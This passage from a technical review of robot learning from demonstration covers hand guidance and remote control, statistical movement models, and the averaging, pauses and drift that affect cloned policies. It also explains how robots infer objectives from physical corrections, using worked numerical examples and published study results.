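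Hand guidance therefore leaves some of the translation to the teacher, who must work out how an arm with different joints should do the task. More complicated bodies make this harder. *A Modular Approach* used motion capture partly because guiding a five-fingered hand while also controlling its position is tricky, and Ravichandar and colleagues say guidance has limited use on robotic hands and legged robots.

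### The pace of a heavy arm

The effort of moving the robot also affects the timing of a guided demonstration. If the robot replays the recording with its original timing, it will pause wherever the teacher stopped to change grip. An engineer can speed up the playback, but that also speeds up the parts the teacher did slowly on purpose.

Praveena and colleagues measured how much worse people perform a task when they work through a robot. They asked 24 novices to stack foam blocks and snap large Lego blocks together in four ways: with a gloved hand, with tongs that carried force sensors and tracking markers, by guiding a robot arm, and by remote control. The novices placed the blocks more accurately, took shorter and smoother paths, and finished faster with their own hand or the tongs than with either robot method. They also found guiding the arm physically strenuous.

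The tongs were meant to keep human skill while ruling out movements that a robot gripper can't copy. People mostly flipped a block with their fingers when their hand was free, but with the tongs they turned the whole arm, as the robot would have to. The tongs have no elbow or shoulder, though, so software still has to find joint angles that take the robot's gripper along the same path.

The exoskeleton in *SEED-UMI* applies a similar idea to a robot hand with many joints. The person and the robot use the same exoskeleton, which also makes the pictures from their wrist cameras match. Sharing the exoskeleton makes it easier to translate the person's movements into the robot's, but part of the translation still has to be learned from data. The designers fit a mapping from the exoskeleton's sensors to the robot's joint positions, using inputs that include recent readings and whether each joint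 is opening or closing. They then replay each demonstration on the robot and use the new readings to refine the mapping.

### Replaying what people recorded

Vanc and colleagues compared hand guidance with two remote controls, which also record demonstrations on the robot itself. With a joystick, participants used separate commands to move and turn the gripper. With gestures, they closed a hand in front of a sensor to take control, and the gripper followed the hand until they opened their hand. With eight participants and two or three variants of each task, the study produced 168 demonstrations. The robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times. About 4% looked likely to damage the robot or the test board, so the researchers ran these only once and counted them as failures.

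| Task | Measure | Hand guidance | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | Successful replays | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| | Demonstration time | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Touching a point with a probe | Successful replays | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| | Demonstration time | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 41.6 s |
| Wrapping a cable | Successful replays | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| | Demonstration time | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |

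Guidance was the fastest method on every task, but it had the lowest success rate on the peg task. Vanc and colleagues attribute the joystick's success there to the simple movement, which was mostly straight down with little turning of the wrist. The guided replays may also have lost some accuracy because a person moved the arm during the demonstration and motors moved it during the replay, whereas with a joystick the motors move it both times.

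Guidance led only slightly on the other two tasks. Each method had 24 demonstrations of probing and 16 of cable wrapping, so a single demonstration accounted for about 4 percentage points in probing and 6 in cable wrapping. On both tasks, guidance beat the joystick by less than that. The time savings are much clearer, particularly with the cable, where guided demonstrations took less than half as long as either alternative.

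All eight participants found guidance the easiest method, although only four rated it the most precise. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its mental demand 1.7 on average, compared with 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures. They rated the joystick the least physically demanding. These ratings fit the idea that guidance spares people from having to turn an intended movement into commands, but makes them handle the weight of the robot's arm.

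All three methods recorded on the robot's own body, but this was not enough to make the replays nearly perfect. Even with guidance, about four in ten attempts at the cable failed in the same scene the person had used. The study did not test the robot with the cable starting somewhere new, which would be harder.

### Training a policy on the recordings

Li and colleagues (2025) compared what a robot learns from hand guidance with what it learns from two kinds of remote control, a virtual-reality controller (the gripper follows its motion) and a spacemouse (a small device for commanding movement and rotation in any direction). One person gave 100 demonstrations with each method for each of three tasks. The researchers trained a separate diffusion policy on each set of demonstrations and tested each policy 20 times, half of them in conditions the training data did not cover.

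Guided demonstrations produced the best policies for opening a drawer, by a large margin, and for turning over the glass. The glass policy succeeded in 70% of trials. For the sanitizer, guided demonstrations produced a worse policy than remote control did.

To find out why, Li and colleagues looked for moments when the arm was in similar positions and measured how much the recorded actions differed. Except with the sanitizer, guided demonstrations were more consistent by this measure, which gives a network fewer conflicting examples to average. The remote demonstrations covered a wider range of positions, and some of that variety probably came from difficulty with the controls. It can still be useful, because a policy trained on a few nearly identical paths has little data on what to do once the arm drifts away from them.

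Li and colleagues therefore mixed a small number of guided demonstrations with a larger number from virtual reality. On the drawer and glass tasks, the mixed sets covered more positions than any single method did, and the resulting policies outperformed the single-method ones by 20% on average. On the glass task, a policy trained on 100 mixed demonstrations succeeded 75% of the time, which is one more success in 20 trials than the policy trained only on guided demonstrations. That gain alone is little reason to prefer mixing for the glass task, but the result suggests that a team can replace much of the tiring guidance with virtual reality without making the policy worse.

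Effort matters here because people who like guidance for a short job avoid it for a long one. In a separate part of the study, 12 students tried all three methods. They needed less practice to feel confident with guidance and found it less frustrating than the remote controls, but most would have chosen a remote control to collect a large dataset.

These policies also show hand guidance at its best, because they learned from one person who had practised all the methods beforehand. Six of the 12 students had little or no experience of training robots. Li and colleagues left those six out when they compared the quality of the recordings, because their demonstrations were too noisy and varied too much from person to person.

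## How do errors and inconsistency get into a learned movement?

Untrained people give a robot noisy, inconsistent recordings to learn from, and the effect of these flaws depends on the learning program. Programs that copy movement, whether by fitting a statistical model or by cloning a policy, can treat a part of the movement as unimportant because the teacher was careless there, or blend two good routes into a bad one. They can also reproduce the teacher's hesitations, and a cloned policy can drift into situations that nobody demonstrated.

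### Spread as a sign of importance

A statistical model estimates how precise each part of a movement has to be from the spread of the demonstrations. Calinon and Billard (2007), in *What is the Teacher's Role in Robot Programming by Demonstration?*, compare dropping a piece of sugar into a tiny cup of coffee with dropping a bouillon cube into a large pan, which requires less precision. The estimate is reliable only if the teacher was careful in the parts of the movement that need precision.

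The task-parameterised Gaussian mixture model applies this reasoning separately to each object in the scene. Calinon (2015), in *A Tutorial on Task-Parameterized Movement Learning and Retrieval*, sets out the steps. Suppose a waiter guides the arm from a counter to a coaster several times. An engineer attaches a coordinate frame to each thing that might matter, here the cup's starting place and the coaster. Each frame has an origin b and a rotation matrix A, and the program converts every recorded point ξ into each frame's coordinates:

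X = A⁻¹(ξ − b)

The program then fits a mixture of Gaussians to the converted recordings. Each Gaussian covers one stretch of the movement and has, in each frame, a mean μ and a covariance Σ, which describes the spread. If the waiter moved the coaster between demonstrations and followed it accurately, the final hand positions are close together when measured from the coaster but spread out when measured from the start.

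When the coaster is somewhere new, the program moves each Gaussian along with its frame, so the mean becomes Aμ + b and the covariance AΣAᵀ. The two frames now usually predict different positions for the hand. The program multiplies their Gaussians together to get a compromise. Along a single line, with predictions m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, the compromise is

x = (m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

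This is an average that gives more weight to the prediction with the smaller variance. Finally, Gaussian mixture regression produces a smooth path.

Suppose the coaster is now 10 cm beyond its usual place. The start frame predicts the usual place, 0 cm, and the coaster frame correctly predicts 10 cm. If both variances are 1, the formula gives 5 cm, and the robot sets the cup down halfway to the coaster. This can happen if the teacher hardly moved the coaster between demonstrations, because the demonstrations then agree equally well in both frames. If sloppy teaching near the coaster raises the second variance to 9 while the first stays at 1, the formula gives (10/9)/(1 + 1/9) = 1 cm, and the robot barely adjusts for the coaster's new position. A teacher could cause this by moving the coaster a few centimetres each time but still putting the cup down in roughly the same place.

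The table extends this invented example to other kinds of teaching. In every row but the first, the teacher moves the coaster between demonstrations, and its positions have a variance of 8.

| How the person teaches | Variance from start (cm²) | Variance from coaster (cm²) | Robot's placement (correct: 10 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly moves the coaster | 1 | 1 | 5 cm |
| Follows the coaster carefully | 9 | 1 | 9 cm |
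| Follows it with a shaky hand | 17 | 9 | 6.5 cm |
| Uses the same spot regardless | 1 | 9 | 1 cm |
| Always stops 3 cm short | 8.1 | 0.1 | 6.9 cm |

A shaky hand does less harm than neglecting the coaster because random scatter raises both variances by the same amount. In the last row, the teacher makes the same mistake every time, so the coaster frame predicts 7 cm with almost no spread. The robot reproduces this mistake to within about a millimetre, more closely than it reproduces the careful teacher's correct placement.

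Calinon also uses the spread to set how stiffly the arm keeps to its path, so the robot would resist a push away from a habitual error. The combined variance is 1/(1/v₁ + 1/v₂), which doesn't depend on how far apart the predictions are. In the first row it is 0.5, smaller than either frame's variance, even though their predictions are 10 cm apart. The arm would therefore hold firmly to a spot 5 cm from the coaster.

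*VIDP* (2026) reports that these models also can't reliably separate nearby motions in opposite directions. A teacher who overshoots the coaster and pulls back would produce two such motions.

Sena, Michael and Howard (2019) point out in *Improving Task-Parameterised Movement Learning Generalisation with Frame-Weighted Trajectory Generation* that the start frame in the standard model pulls the robot's hand slightly off target. Their version gives more weight to whichever frame matters at each moment, based on the variance in the data, and tunes this weighting by checking how well the model reproduces the demonstrations. They tested it on demonstrations from 36 novices, who each taught the robot three times to pick an unhealthy plant out of a tray of 100 and drop it in a bucket.

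The change cut errors in the grasping position by about 30%. On clean simulated data, it had cut the average error at the ends of the path from 1.10 to 0.04. Sena and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to noise, which left less information about which frame mattered at each step. They measured the grasping error against the average hand position in the demonstrations. This assumes that the novices grasped the plants correctly, so a robot that copied a novice's consistently wrong grip would still have scored well.

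### Pressing buttons with a PR2

Sakr and colleagues used this kind of model to measure how people's hand-guided demonstrations affect what a robot learns. They recruited 27 people, aged 22 on average, whose robotics experience ranged from none to six years or more. The participants guided one arm of a PR2, a mobile robot with two seven-joint arms, to press buttons on a cardboard box. The arm could easily reach one face of the box, but people had to manoeuvre it round the box in a tight space to reach the other.

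Each face had nine buttons. Participants pressed all nine in three rounds per face, which made 54 demonstrations per session, and repeated the session on another day. The experimenter told them that the robot would learn from their demonstrations and should then be able to press a button anywhere on the face, but gave no advice on how to guide it.

Sakr and colleagues trained a separate model on each round of nine demonstrations, then tested it on the nine demonstrated positions and on 49 others across the same face. A generated movement succeeded if the tip of the arm reached a sphere 3 cm wide around the target without the arm hitting itself or the box. They called demonstrations high quality if the model's success rate on the demonstrated positions passed a threshold, regardless of how the movement looked.

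Models that did well on the demonstrated buttons usually did well on the new positions. Sakr and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 in the preprint and 0.76 in the published version, which uses a rank-based measure because the data were not normally distributed. Some correlation is unsurprising when the same model reaches neighbouring points on the same face, so the result is weak evidence about whether a good teacher of one task is also a good teacher of another.

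Twelve participants, the fast adapters, scored above 80% on both faces in the first session. The other fifteen were slow adapters.

| | Demonstrated buttons, session 1 | Demonstrated buttons, session 2 | New positions, session 1 | New positions, session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adapters | 81% | 90% | 78% | 83% |
| Slow adapters | 60% | 86% | 61% | 76% |

The slow adapters nearly caught up with the others. Sakr and colleagues formed the groups from first-session scores, so some people were probably classed as slow because they had an unusually bad day, and would have improved anyway. This selection effect can't explain the rise across the whole sample, from 70% to 88% on the demonstrated buttons. Most of the improvement was on the difficult face, where the slow adapters averaged about 49% in the first session and reached 87% by the last round.

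Self-reported robotics experience did not predict well who would teach well. Six of the twelve fast adapters and four of the fifteen slow adapters reported earlier experience. The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups are too small to show whether it is real.

More data did not make up for poor data. On the difficult face, models that learned from nine high-quality demonstrations by slow adapters performed 14% better than models that learned from 27 of mixed quality. Both groups did badly in the very first round, and Sakr and colleagues suggest discarding a person's first demonstrations whatever experience they claim. (How much practice or instruction people need is a question for a later section.)

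Sakr and colleagues did not establish which flaws caused the failures. One possible cause is that teachers neglected the position of the robot's elbow. The software used the arm's spare joint to stay close to the nearest demonstration, so the robot could reproduce an awkward posture and collide with something.

### Averaging two good routes

A robot can also learn a bad route from demonstrations that contain no mistakes. Suppose a vase stands between the counter and the table, and the teacher takes the cup 10 cm to the left of it in half the demonstrations and 10 cm to the right in the other half. If the learning program averages them, the resulting route goes straight through the vase.

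A simple cloned policy will choose this route because of how it learns. It gives one action for each situation, and training minimises the squared difference from what people did. If the policy steers to position a, with left negative and right positive, its average error is

½(a + 10)² + ½(a − 10)² = a² + 100

This is smallest when a = 0, where the vase stands. A single Gaussian has the same problem because its mean is 0, and its variance of 100 also implies that precision hardly matters beside the vase. A mixture can put a separate Gaussian on each route, but the regression step merges the routes again if it averages the positions at each moment.

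Differences in timing can cause the same problem. If the teacher lifts the cup over an open laptop three seconds into one demonstration and five seconds into another, averaging the two recordings second by second puts the cup at half height at both moments. Sakr and colleagues mention a standard precaution, dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses recordings so that matching parts line up.

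*Hyper-DP3* (2026) describes averaging of this kind as a source of poor and sometimes unsafe behaviour in traditional behaviour cloning. A policy can avoid this averaging by outputting a mixture of possible actions and picking one. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) removed the mixture from policies trained on six people's demonstrations. Success fell markedly, by 58% in relative terms on a task in which two robot arms pass a hammer between them.

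Diffusion policies also avoid averaging because they can represent several distinct ways of acting, as *Diffusion Policy* (2023) explains. Different starting noise can produce a path to the left or the right of the vase, and few sampled paths should fall in between.

Such a policy instead copies the range of things people did, including the bad ones. If one demonstration in five knocks the vase, a policy that matched the data perfectly would knock it about one time in five. Mandlekar and colleagues tested an extreme case with a mixture policy. One operator moved a can into a bin 100 times and threw it outside the bin another 100 times, from the same starting positions. The policy succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 100% for one that learned from 200 competent demonstrations. The 70% figure is on the high side because it comes from the version that did best during training.

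### Pauses and slow movement

A cloned policy can't distinguish irrelevant pauses from intended ones. At the start of a recording, the arm may sit still while the teacher gets ready. This gives the network a series of nearly identical training examples in which the correct action is to stay still. If the policy then keeps the arm still, the situation doesn't change, so it may do the same again.

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, showed that idle time at the start of demonstrations can keep a robot from starting to move. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations of picking up a green ball and putting it in a basket, moving one arm by hand while a second, low-cost arm copied it. A diffusion policy trained on these recordings rarely started moving. Cowling then cut the idle stretch from the start of each demonstration, a median of 2.8 seconds or about 84 camera frames. This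 fixed the failure to start, but the policy still succeeded in only about half its trials at best.

Other policies reacted differently to the same idle stretch. ACT, which also learns from scratch, succeeded in 37 of 40 trials with 100 untrimmed demonstrations. It carries out 100 actions before using new camera images, whereas the diffusion policy carries out only 24. At 30 actions a second, ACT's 100 actions take 3.3 seconds, longer than the typical pause, which may be why it got through. This can't be the whole explanation, because SmolVLA and π0.5 both carry out 50 actions at a time, and only SmolVLA often failed to start, staying still in 47% of trials. Both are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and they had already learned from other robots' data. Cowling did not test SmolVLA on trimmed recordings, so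 the cause of its failures is less certain.

The operator's pause in this study was not a mistake in any ordinary sense, since many people would assume that a demonstration begins when they start to move. In kinesthetic teaching, the equivalent pause would come between starting the recording and getting a good grip on the arm.

Robots also learn slow movement from slow demonstrations. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, returned to two of the simulated tasks that Mandlekar and colleagues had recorded, putting a square nut on a rod and moving a can between bins. They compared demonstrations from the two most experienced operators with those from the two least experienced. All four had controlled the simulated robot remotely. On the nut task, the inexperienced operators' demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long on average.

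Policies that learned from the inexperienced operators were also slower, taking 1.95 times as long to get from the grasp to the rod when they completed the task in a single grasp. Pauses explained little of the operators' slowness. After Guo and colleagues removed every moment when the robot's hand was moving at less than 2 cm per second, the inexperienced operators' demonstrations were still 1.81 times as long. So although trimming idle time can help a robot to start, it won't make a policy that learned from slow teachers much faster.

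Some attempts failed only because they ran out of time. With a limit of 25 seconds, policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded 35% of the time when the operators were inexperienced and 55% when they were experienced. With a limit of 100 seconds, the rates were 52% and 57%. On the can task, however, extra time closed much less of the gap, so slowness can't explain everything wrong with the inexperienced operators' demonstrations.

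The effect of an unnecessary detour depends on how often the teacher makes it. If one demonstration in five swings 10 cm out of the way, a model that averages the demonstrations will bend its path by 2 cm. If all five do, the model keeps the whole detour, and the small variance between demonstrations marks it as essential.

### Drifting away from the demonstrations

A cloned policy learns what to do in the situations the teacher reached. Once it controls the robot, each action affects the next situation, so a small error can put the arm slightly outside the demonstrations. The policy is less accurate there, so the next error is likely to be larger.

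Errors build up quickly over a task. Suppose a policy makes 200 decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of taking the arm off the demonstrated path, and never finds its way back. On average, it will spend about 19 steps off the path. If each error affected only one step, the average would be 0.2. Doubling the task to 400 decisions nearly quadruples the average, to about 71 steps. A teacher who works at half speed also roughly doubles the number of decisions, although each may then be easier to get right.

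Models that store a whole trajectory are less exposed to this than cloned policies, because they have a path to return to. Small numerical errors build up when software converts a path for the hand into joint movements, so Sakr and colleagues added a feedback term that constantly pulls the hand back towards the planned path.

Statistical models have difficulty when the scene, rather than the arm's position, differs from the demonstrations. Calinon fitted a general-purpose regression to four demonstrations and used it to generate movements with the target object in new places. It did well when the object was near the demonstrated positions, but when the object was far away, the movements tended to become an average of the four demonstrations. Attaching coordinate frames to the objects is meant to prevent this.

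Untrained teachers can make drift worse by handling the same situation differently each time, which makes the policy less accurate at every step. Drift can also get worse if an experimenter discards every demonstration that contains a slip, because the policy then never sees a recovery. Keeping those demonstrations provides examples of recovery, but the policy may learn to slip as well. Guo and colleagues did observe some recovery, finding that some of the late successes came after the robot had lost its grip and grasped the nut again.

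Drift also makes it hard to judge a policy from recordings alone, because predicting a person's next action in a recorded situation doesn't test what the policy does in situations it has created itself. Engineers normally choose the version of a network that best predicts demonstrations it has not trained on. Mandlekar and colleagues found that the success rate of this version, or of the last one trained, could be 10% to 100% lower than that of the best version available.

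### Mixing good and bad teachers

Demonstrations collected from many people will vary in quality. Mandlekar and colleagues studied this before today's large robot policies existed. Six people, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, each gave 50 demonstrations per task by remotely controlling a simulated robot. The table gives success rates for two kinds of cloned policy, one that acts only on the current situation and one with a short memory.

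| Demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 from adequate operators | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 from experienced operators | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 200, half inexperienced and half experienced | 76.0% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the experienced operators' hurt the policy without memory and helped the policy with memory, at least on the nut task. On the can task, the policy with memory had almost no room to improve. Mandlekar and colleagues note that people don't act only on what is in front of them. If an operator stops above the nut and then descends, the arm stays in the same position throughout the pause, and a memory of the preceding moments may help a policy tell one part of the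 pause from another.

Guo and colleagues used these recordings to measure how many poor demonstrations it takes to replace a good one. On the nut task with the 25-second limit, reaching the same success rate took 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the inexperienced operators as from the experienced ones. If each demonstration kept its value in a mixture, a set with half from each group would need to be 1.22 times as large as one from the experienced operators alone. The mixed set actually had to be 13% larger than that.

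Mixing demonstrations from experienced and inexperienced operators still did extra harm when the robot had more time. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, policies trained on the mixed set succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained only on the inexperienced operators' demonstrations. Replacing half of the poor demonstrations with good ones made the robot slightly worse. Even combining demonstrations from the two experienced operators lowered success compared with using the same number from one of them.

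Slow operators' longer recordings supplied 66% of the training examples in an evenly mixed set, so Guo and colleagues checked whether those operators had too much influence. Giving each demonstration equal weight did not remove the extra disadvantage. Their results fit other researchers' explanation that people who work at different speeds demonstrate different actions in identical situations. If one person's hand moves 2 cm in the next half second and another's moves 1 cm, the network can't match both with a single prediction.

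A team may still benefit from keeping its poor demonstrations. When Guo and colleagues kept all the good demonstrations and added an equal number of poor ones, success rose at each of the four dataset sizes they tried. Sakr and colleagues found that a small good set beat a larger mixed one, but they used a different kind of model and selected the good demonstrations by how well the robot had performed with them. Guo's evidence comes from only four people, who worked by remote control in simulation. People guiding a heavy arm by hand probably differ in speed too, and this could plausibly do similar harm, but nobody in these studies measured it.

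It is also unclear that people can recognise which demonstrations are good for a robot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes diffusion policies that did better on a selection of demonstrations of lower perceived quality. In one task, choosing the higher-quality demonstrations made results worse because they showed a strategy that broke down easily when the robot tried it. (Measures for finding bad demonstrations in advance get their own section.)

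Large pretrained policies can learn a great deal from imperfect data. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained three vision-language-action models on 5,000 simulated demonstrations from ordinary operators, who sometimes hesitated or took detours. They then fine-tuned each model on 354 demonstrations of 24 other tasks. Pretraining on the imperfect demonstrations raised success on these tasks from 8.8% to 57.4% for π0.5 and from 6.2% to 25.8% for X-VLA, but only from 2.5% to 5.1% for SmolVLA.

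Yan and colleagues also labelled each demonstration with a quality score from 1 to 5, based on how steadily it progressed towards the goal. The model received this score along with the instruction during pretraining, and the researchers set it to 5 at test time. Compared with pretraining on the same data without labels, this raised SmolVLA's success rate to about 8.8% and X-VLA's to 27.8%. π0.5, the strongest of the three, gained only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance in 1,200 trials. One possible reason is that π0.5 had already been trained on a large collection of real robot demonstrations, so the flaws in another 5,000 had less influence on it. A person who teaches a robot a new task by hand usually provides far fewer demonstrations, so their habits are likely to shape much more of what the robot learns about the task.

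## How does an accidental push change the objective a robot infers?

A robot that copies a teacher's movements usually repeats a slip at the point in the task where the teacher made it. But if the robot infers an objective, a single slip can affect the whole task, because the robot replans its entire path to suit the new objective. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table, and a waiter presses the arm down but also accidentally twists its wrist a little, tilting the cup. The robot's sensors detect both changes, but not that the waiter meant only to lower the cup.

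In 2017, Losey and colleagues published the first version of their method for learning from such physical corrections, and much of the later work builds on it. The method updates the objective while the person is still pushing, so the robot can do the rest of the task differently.

### From a force to an objective

The robot starts with an estimate θ̂ of the person's weights and plans the path ξ_r that scores highest under this estimate. A spring-like controller then moves the arm along the path.

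Losey and colleagues argue that returning to the old plan after a push makes sense only if the push was a disturbance. Pushing takes effort, so a person who liked the robot's path would have no reason to do it. A deliberate push is evidence that the person prefers another path and that the robot's weights are therefore wrong.

The push only shows where the person wants the arm at one moment. To guess the rest of the path, the robot bends its own plan:

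ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

Here ξ_h is the path that the robot assumes the person intends. U_h contains the torques from the push at the moment it happens and zeros for every other moment, and μ sets how far a given push bends the path. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so multiplying by its inverse spreads the push along the path while keeping the start and end fixed.

With the version of A that Losey and colleagues used, the change shrinks evenly towards both ends of the path. If a push halfway along the path turns a joint by 8 degrees, the intended path has that joint turned by 4 degrees at the quarter and three-quarter points. The robot spreads an accidental twist of the wrist in the same way, so a momentary tilt of the cup becomes a tilt along most of the path.

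Next, the robot needs a model of why someone would choose ξ_h. Losey and colleagues use the noisily optimal teacher, with a penalty for effort:

P(ξ_h|ξ_r;θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ_h;θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The penalty, scaled by the constant λ, makes paths far from the robot's plan less likely because reaching them takes more pushing. To get exact probabilities, the robot would have to sum the exponential over every path the person might have intended, which takes too long while someone is pushing the arm. Losey and colleagues approximate the sum using the robot's current path. The resulting probability depends on the weights only through R(ξ_h;θ) − R(ξ_r;θ), the amount by which the intended path outscores the planned one.

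Maximising that difference alone would make the weights grow without limit, so the robot also assumes that the true weights are probably close to the ones it already has. It represents this assumption with a bell-shaped distribution of variance α. The best new weights are then the ones that maximise

θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ̂‖²/(2α)

The first part favours weights that give the person's path a better score than the robot's, and the second part penalises large changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r) = (θ − θ̂)/α, which rearranges into the update rule:

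θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

A feature's weight goes up if the intended path has more of that feature than the planned path, and goes down if the intended path has less. α is the learning rate.

The robot then replans with the new weights and repeats this at the next time step. Losey and colleagues replan from the start of the task rather than from the arm's current position. If the plan always passed through the current position, the person would feel no resistance and could not tell by touch whether more correction was needed.

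The robot treats each time step of a push as separate evidence, so a longer push usually changes the weights more. Someone who leans on the arm for a second while reaching for a napkin may change the objective more than someone who gives it a quick, deliberate nudge.

A button can keep out accidents like this. *PAKT* (2026) describes a system in which a robot arm learns by trial and error and people can guide it by hand only while holding down a button. The button doesn't filter out the accidental part of a deliberate correction, because the system adds everything it records during an intervention to its training data.

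### Learning from every change or only the largest

In the coffee example, the update rule changes the weight for cup tilt even though the waiter tilted the cup by accident. Suppose the two features, closeness to the table and cup tilt, both start with a weight of 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The waiter's push raises closeness by 0.4 and tilt by 0.1, so the rule adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the weight for closeness and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the weight for tilt.

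The weight for tilt is small but positive, so the robot now values tilting. Because the score is linear, tilting the cup further always adds to it. When the robot replans, it may tilt the cup more than the waiter did, unless tilting lowers the score through another feature.

To undo the mistake, the waiter has to lower tilt by 0.1. If levelling the cup also lifts the arm and lowers closeness by 0.1, the weight for closeness falls from 0.2 to 0.15. The waiter may then have to press the arm down again.

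Losey and colleagues call this rule all-at-once learning, because it updates the weight of every feature that changed. Their alternative, one-at-a-time learning, assumes that the person wants to change only one feature at any moment, so the robot has to work out which one. If the waiter wanted to change only the weight for closeness, the ideal push would change the features in the same way as replanning with a slightly different weight for closeness. The robot could calculate the ideal push for each weight and choose the weight whose ideal push best matched the actual one, but this calculation is too slow to do during a push. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, and the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

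| Change in closeness and tilt | Added to the weights, all at once | Added to the weights, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 and +0.1 | 0.2 and 0.05 | 0.2 and 0 |
| +0.2 and +0.3 | 0.1 and 0.15 | 0 and 0.15 |

In the first row, one-at-a-time learning removes the mistake. In the second, the waiter twists the robot's wrist more than they lower its arm, so the robot learns only the mistake. With all-at-once learning, it would also have learned part of what the waiter wanted.

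Which feature changed most also depends on how the engineer scales them, since centimetres above a table and degrees of tilt have no common unit. Losey and colleagues scaled their features to be equally sensitive. If an engineer doubled the scale for tilt, a push that changed height by +0.2 and tilt by +0.15 would be recorded as +0.2 and +0.3, and the robot would learn the mistake instead of the intention.

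### Tests with noisy pushes

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation of a robot carrying coffee across a two-dimensional world. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table and did not care how close it came to their own body. The person corrected the robot whenever it strayed too far from the path they wanted. When these corrections were perfect, both rules led to the same behaviour.

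The researchers then made the corrections noisy and biased, so that the person tended to pull the cup towards themselves while trying to lower it. Over 100 simulations, this person corrected the all-at-once robot in an average of 5.24 time steps, and the one-at-a-time robot in 3.56. The all-at-once robot learned early that the cup should be near the person, so the person spent part of the task undoing this.

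Before testing the two rules on people, Losey and colleagues checked whether learning from pushes was useful. Ten people with technical backgrounds corrected a seven-joint arm that either learned from their pushes or returned to its old path. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the robot that did not learn, but they did not find it more predictable. One person said that after a hard enough push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode". The robot had only one weight to learn in each task, so this study could not show whether a push meant for one feature would change another.

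Twelve other people took part in the comparison of the two rules. Eleven had technical backgrounds, and none had used the robot before. The robot carried a cup too high above a table in one task, and both too high and at the wrong angle in the other. Participants watched the robot's original movement and the movement they were supposed to teach, then corrected the robot as it worked. The table compares the results of one-at-a-time and all-at-once learning.

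| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup orientation after learning | Better | Better |
| Distance from table after learning | Worse | Better |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

When people needed to correct only the cup's height, one-at-a-time learning protected the cup's orientation, which was already right, but interfered with learning the height. This may be because, as in the second push of the worked example, the robot discarded the change in height whenever the cup's angle changed more than its height.

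In the simulation, one-at-a-time learning had a clear advantage even though only one weight was wrong. Real people's accidental changes may sometimes have been larger than their intended ones, and the simulated person's bias may have been too mild to show what happens in that case.

When the robot learned one feature at a time, participants agreed less with statements such as "I had to try to undo corrections that I gave to the robot" and thought it was better at updating what they had meant to change. However, they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching the task, and the two rules did not differ significantly in how much force people used or how long they pushed. The paths the arm followed during the task were about equally good overall, perhaps because people could push it back when it went wrong.

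The study's conditions also favored the robot more than an ordinary workplace would, because the researchers told participants which features the robot could account for, which rule it was using and how the rules differed. A waiter who did not know that the robot learned about only one feature at a time might try to lower and level the cup in a single movement, and the robot would ignore half of the correction.

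### How sure the robot is of each weight

Both rules keep a single best guess for each weight and no record of how much evidence supports it. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives the example of a robot carrying coffee near a laptop that stands close to a table. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop, which also moves it away from the table. A robot with only a best guess will avoid both from then on, even if the person wouldn't have minded it crossing the table.

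Their solution is a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating something hidden from noisy measurements. It replaces the learning rate α with a gain K:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + K(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

K = PHᵀ(HPHᵀ + N)⁻¹

P is the robot's uncertainty about the weights, and N is the amount of noise it expects in a correction. H describes how much the features of the best path would change if the weights changed. After each correction, the robot reduces its uncertainty to (I − KH)P, where I is the identity matrix. The full version also adds a little uncertainty at each step, in case the person's preferences shift.

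If there is a single weight, and P, H and N all start at 1, the gain is 0.5 for the first correction, 0.33 for the second, 0.25 for the third and about 0.09 for the tenth. An accidental tilt therefore does much less damage in the tenth correction than in the first, when the robot has the least information about the person.

If the laptop is so far from the robot's path that the weight the robot gives it doesn't affect the plan, H and the gain are both zero for that feature. The robot learns nothing about laptops from a push in that scene. Losey and O'Malley use this to choose scenes from which the robot will learn more. A robot equally unsure about the laptop and the table starts between them, while one unsure mainly about the table starts nearer the table.

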